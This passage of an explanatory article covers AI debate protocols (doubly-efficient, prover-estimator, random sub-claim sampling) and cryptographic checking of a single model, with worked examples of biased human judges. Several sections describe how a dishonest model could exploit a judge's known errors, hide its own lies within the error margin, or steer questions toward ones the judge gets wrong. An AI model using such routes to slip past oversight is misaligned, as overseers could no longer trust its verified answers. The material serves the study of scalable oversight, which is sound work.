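They concluded that people can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would reveal a problem. The argument must be either small enough that these checks would find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless it has many flaws.

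### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice avoids hidden flaws by writing out every step in a form a person could judge. Bob can then check the steps and point to a wrong one. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, and the number of questions for the judge doesn't grow with the length of the solution.

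However, a solution in this form may be far too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that answers a question quickly, using shortcuts it learned in training. Justifying the same answer in steps that people can judge might take as much text as the model's entire training data.

The protocol also has to allow for variation in human answers. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study because of a clear flaw in its methods. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, say 75%. If Bob disputes that estimate, human raters judge whether the study has the flaw, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

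Errors too small for the raters to detect could still add up. For example, a plan might need 100 approvals, each of which people would certainly give. If Alice puts each approval at 99%, a small group of raters couldn't show that she was wrong, but the plan's estimated chance of getting all 100 falls from 100% to 37%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the full computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final verdict changes by less than K × δ. K is about 100 for the plan, but only about 8 for a majority vote over 99 evenly balanced judgments. The judge must answer the disputed question a number of times that grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, that number is about 20 million even when K is 1, although a proof doesn't need practical constants.

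Even that much repetition removes only random error. But the Lipschitz condition also limits the harm from a mild bias. If the Lipschitz constant K is 8 and the bias moves no answer's probability by more than 2 percentage points, the final verdict's probability moves by less than 16 points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the full computation to give the right verdict more than two thirds of the time, so with this bias it would still be right more than half the time.

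The condition guarantees nothing when the judge always gets a particular question wrong, because the probability of that answer then changes by 100 percentage points and K × δ is too large to rule anything out. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work when the oracle is wrong about a limited set of questions.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, Alice no longer has to write out the whole argument, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each of her sub-claims is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

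Suppose Alice claims that a number has no factor in any of ten ranges, but exactly one range contains a factor and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each range a 90% chance of having no factor. If Alice says that one of his estimates is too low and the judge decides whether that range contains a factor, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero because she can't tell which range contains the factor.

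A dishonest Bob can use the same defence against a true claim. Suppose Alice's claim needs ten sub-claims and all ten are true. Bob can say that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives the claim a 0% chance of being true and each sub-claim a 90% chance. Bob is wrong about the claim by 100 percentage points, but Alice can show an error of only 10 points on any one sub-claim.

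Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments by requiring *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε when each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument with ten necessary sub-claims has a ρ of 10. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level to make up for the shrinking errors that Alice can expose.

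The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the current authors found the error, and the definition now uses each sub-claim's overall probability.

Alice needs a stable argument to win with a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limit because their protocol can't be used to distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Bob can still beat false claims on average, even when Alice's arguments are unstable. With d levels of sub-claims, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Bob can limit any Alice's expected payoff to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

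The limit on Bob's work grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims per level. One factor in this limit is about a billion for 10 sub-claims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that divide into a few parts at each level.

### Picking sub-claims at random

Li and colleagues designed a protocol that works with many more sub-claims. Bob only has to measure how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors and then pick a sub-claim at random. The debaters agree beforehand on a rule for combining sub-claims (such as a majority vote), the number of levels d, and a sensitivity limit ρ.

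1. Alice answers the question.
2. She divides it into sub-claims and says which are true. If her overall answer doesn't follow under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation.
5. Alice defends her answer to that sub-claim by repeating the process from step 2, until the debate has gone down d levels.
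6. The judge answers the last question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

The measure in step 3 is *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims for which changing all of Alice's answers would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The argument's fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. In step 4, Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

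If Alice's conclusion is false but follows from her answers, then her wrong answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the weights of all her answers add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each of the d levels, so he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

In the earlier example, a modelling assumption is justified if at least 50 of 99 papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 do, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. For a two-thirds majority, the sensitivity approaches 4 as the number of papers grows. If a claim is true only when all n of its sub-claims are true, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity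 is n.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to reverse it | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 papers support it; it needs 50 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |
| 66 of 99 support it; it needs 50 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 61 of 99 support it; it needs 50 | 12 | 5.1 | at least 20% |
| 50 of 99 support it; it needs 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 99 of 99 support it; it needs 99 | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

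These differences multiply as the debate goes deeper. With three levels and a limit of 4, Bob catches a false claim in at least one of every 64 debates on average, and 293 debates give him a 99% chance of catching it at least once. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, the complete tree has 970,299 leaves. When every claim needs all its sub-claims, Bob may catch a false one only once in that many debates, which is no better than picking leaves at random.

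The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, so each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. If every step of an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the protocol must ask the judge at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions to reach the right verdict with 90% probability. For three levels and a ρ of 4, that is at least 52 questions.

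The proof compares two oracles that differ on a small set of leaves, chosen so that the change reverses the conclusion and a checker is unlikely to look at any of them. One oracle could be an accurate judge and the other a biased one, so the proof also shows how hard a bias can be to find. Suppose that in a three-level argument, 66 of each claim's 99 sub-claims support it, and a reliable expert rechecks the judge's answers at 10 leaves. However the expert chooses those leaves, there is some set of errors that reverses the conclusion and leaves the expert at most a 17% chance of finding even one of the errors.

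### The 99 papers before a biased judge

Li and colleagues assume that the judge's answers are correct, but we can use their definitions to work out what happens when some are wrong. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption and the judge wrongly rejects 5 of those. The judge then counts 61 papers in support, which is still a majority, so the conclusion is correct.

Alice can still lose by telling the truth. If she says that 66 papers support the assumption, and Bob knows the judge's mistakes, he can ignore the random choice in step 4 and pick one of the 5 misread papers. The judge then disagrees with her about that paper, and she loses. Designers could make the random choice themselves, which would limit her losses to 5 debates in 66. But if they held 20 debates and accepted her answer only if she won them all, they would reject her true answer 79% of the time.

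She can avoid this by saying that 61 papers support the assumption and rejecting the same 5 papers as the judge. Bob then has nothing to exploit, and her conclusion is true. But she has made five false statements to defend it, and training would reward her for them. The guarantee still holds for her conclusion despite the judge's bias, but it doesn't extend to each step of her argument.

Even this strategy works only if the sensitivity limit allows it. An argument from 61 papers has a sensitivity of 5.1, so Alice loses at step 3 if the limit is 4. She would need to claim at least 66 papers to stay under that limit, which would expose her to the judge's mistakes again. With that limit, she has no safe way to defend a true claim that she could defend before an accurate judge.

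A strict limit also makes false answers harder to defend. If the judge misreads 17 of the 66 papers that support the assumption, the judge counts 49 papers for it and 50 against, and reaches the wrong conclusion. But a debater who says the assumption is unjustified then has a sensitive argument, because changing the judgment on one paper would reverse the result. The table shows when Alice can match the judge on every paper and stay within the limit.

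| Sensitivity limit | Misread papers for which the true answer is safe | Misread papers for which the false answer is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 33 or more |
| 6 | up to 7 | 26 or more |
| 10 | up to 11 | 22 or more |
| 50 | up to 16 | 17 or more |

If the limit is 6 and between 8 and 25 papers are misread, Alice cannot safely defend either answer. A stricter rule prevents more false answers from winning but leaves more questions undecided, as with Bob's power to overturn judgments.

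Stability also limits the damage when mistakes tend to occur together. Suppose the judge misreads each of the 66 papers with probability 5%. If the mistakes are independent, 17 of them almost never occur at once. If they share a cause, they might all occur together, but stability, by definition, still limits the chance of a wrong conclusion to 3.9 × 5%, or about 19%. This limit grows with each level. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, a 1% error rate at the leaves can produce a wrong conclusion up to 64% of the time.

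The share of leaves that must be misjudged to reverse a conclusion shrinks in the same way. With one level, 17 misread papers out of 99 are enough, or 17%. If the verdict on each paper depends on 99 smaller checks, 66 of them in its favour, then 17 wrong checks on each of 17 papers are enough, which is 289 of 9,801 leaves, or 2.9%. A third level lowers the share to 0.5%. Random errors would rarely fall in this pattern, but debaters who can choose how to divide a claim may find divisions in which the judge's mistakes do.

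### Checking one model without an opponent

For robust computations, a cryptographic check can replace the second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi point out that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer may change later questions that depend on it, and the definition counts only the new errors at each stage.

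Their most efficient version works as follows:

1. The model carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change the list later.
3. It proves, using an established cryptographic method, that it knows a list with this fingerprint that leads to the claimed output.
4. A checker picks 2/ε questions at random, and the model reveals its answers to them.
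5. The checker puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects the output if any answer differs.

If more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong, the sample misses all of them at most about 14% of the time, and repeating the check reduces that chance further. When ε is 10%, the checker needs 20 questions, whether the full computation involves a thousand or a million. The guarantee covers only models with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could break the cryptography.

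No method of this kind can work for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved this in 2025, according to Chen, Kalai and Xi. If the output depends on every answer being right, a checker can't safely skip any of them. The condition is closely related to the one in debate, and Li and colleagues show that an ε-robust computation has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε.

A biased judge uses up part of the margin for error. Suppose ε is 10% and the judge is wrong about 5% of the questions in the computation. The output is still right if the model accurately predicts the judge's answers. But a dishonest model could combine the judge's mistakes with lies of its own, so the checker has to limit the lies to 5%, which takes 40 questions instead of 20. If the judge is wrong about 9%, the checker needs 200 questions. If the judge is wrong about 10% or more, there is no margin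 left.

This calculation assumes that the questions are fixed in advance. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest model could use its few undetected lies to steer the computation towards questions the judge gets wrong. The judge's error rate would then have to stay below 5% on those questions too.

### When the bias concerns one topic

Chen, Kalai and Xi think it natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on a few of their answers wouldn't mean much. But a computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers can still fail with a judge who is wrong 1% of the time overall, because a bias can concentrate the errors on one topic, and many of the computation's questions may be about that topic.

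For example, a judge might wrongly reject half of the studies that use an unfamiliar statistical method. If the method comes up in 2% of questions, the judge's overall error rate from this bias is only 1%. But a review that requires 1,000 judgments might include 400 about studies that use the method. The judge would get 200 of the 1,000 judgments wrong, an error rate of 20%, which is twice what the computation can tolerate.

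The random check compares the model's answers with the judge's, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. A model that has learned the judge's bias gives the same wrong answers as the judge, and even checking all 1,000 questions would find no disagreement.

Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making a task more robust through redundancy, by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This corrects mistakes that depend on the wording or on the person. It doesn't help if everyone distrusts a research method however the question is worded, because the same share of answers will be wrong. A review would be more robust if it also drew on studies that used other methods, since the judge's bias wouldn't affect those.

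### Questions without a stable argument

Some important claims are true only if every part is right. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. The claim that a draft law contains no such phrase depends on every clause, so for a law with 500 clauses, the argument has a sensitivity of 500. A judge who reliably overlooks one kind of phrase could miss the only clause that matters.

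The claims that a program has no security hole and that an AI agent will never take a catastrophic action have the same structure, the second only if one such action is enough to cause a disaster. In UK AISI's safety case, sabotage requires many bad actions, which leaves some room for misjudgments.

Mathematical proofs also depend on every step, but a computer can check each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and using prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. This would keep the judge's bias out of the mathematical steps, although somebody would still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the debaters say it does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it an optimistic hope that all relevant questions will divide neatly into these two kinds of claim.

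Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough for debate to verify. For example, an expert with long experience may be rightly 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for restricted kinds of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or finding reasons to trust what a model has learned from its data without verifying each answer through debate.

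*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to accept more honest arguments that are long and fragile. Bob would challenge Alice to solve problems similar to her sub-claims, which he would construct so that he already knew the answers. Solving them would be evidence that she could also have found a flaw in her own argument. The idea works for some kinds of problem and fails for others. Li and colleagues also suggest exploiting Alice's limited computing power, or no longer treating human judgment as a black box. They doubt that the second option could help as much as it does in mathematics, where a checker can use the code of the computation, because nobody can read the code of human judgment.

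An argument with plenty of evidence may be less stable than it looks. The sensitivity of 3.9 for 66 supporting papers comes from a rule that counts each paper separately. If all 66 rely on the same faulty dataset, a single error undermines them all. A judge who overlooks the shared dataset may accept a majority vote as a fair rule. The mistake is then in the rule itself, and neither random sampling nor a sensitivity limit can detect it.

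This problem may be worse when AI systems produce the evidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing safety research may produce more correlated results than human researchers do, because the agents share weights, data and training methods. Training also skews their mistakes toward those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Even if each result is correct, people could combine the results into an overconfident judgment that a system is safe. The online version adds that debate and similar methods may fail at this task because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.
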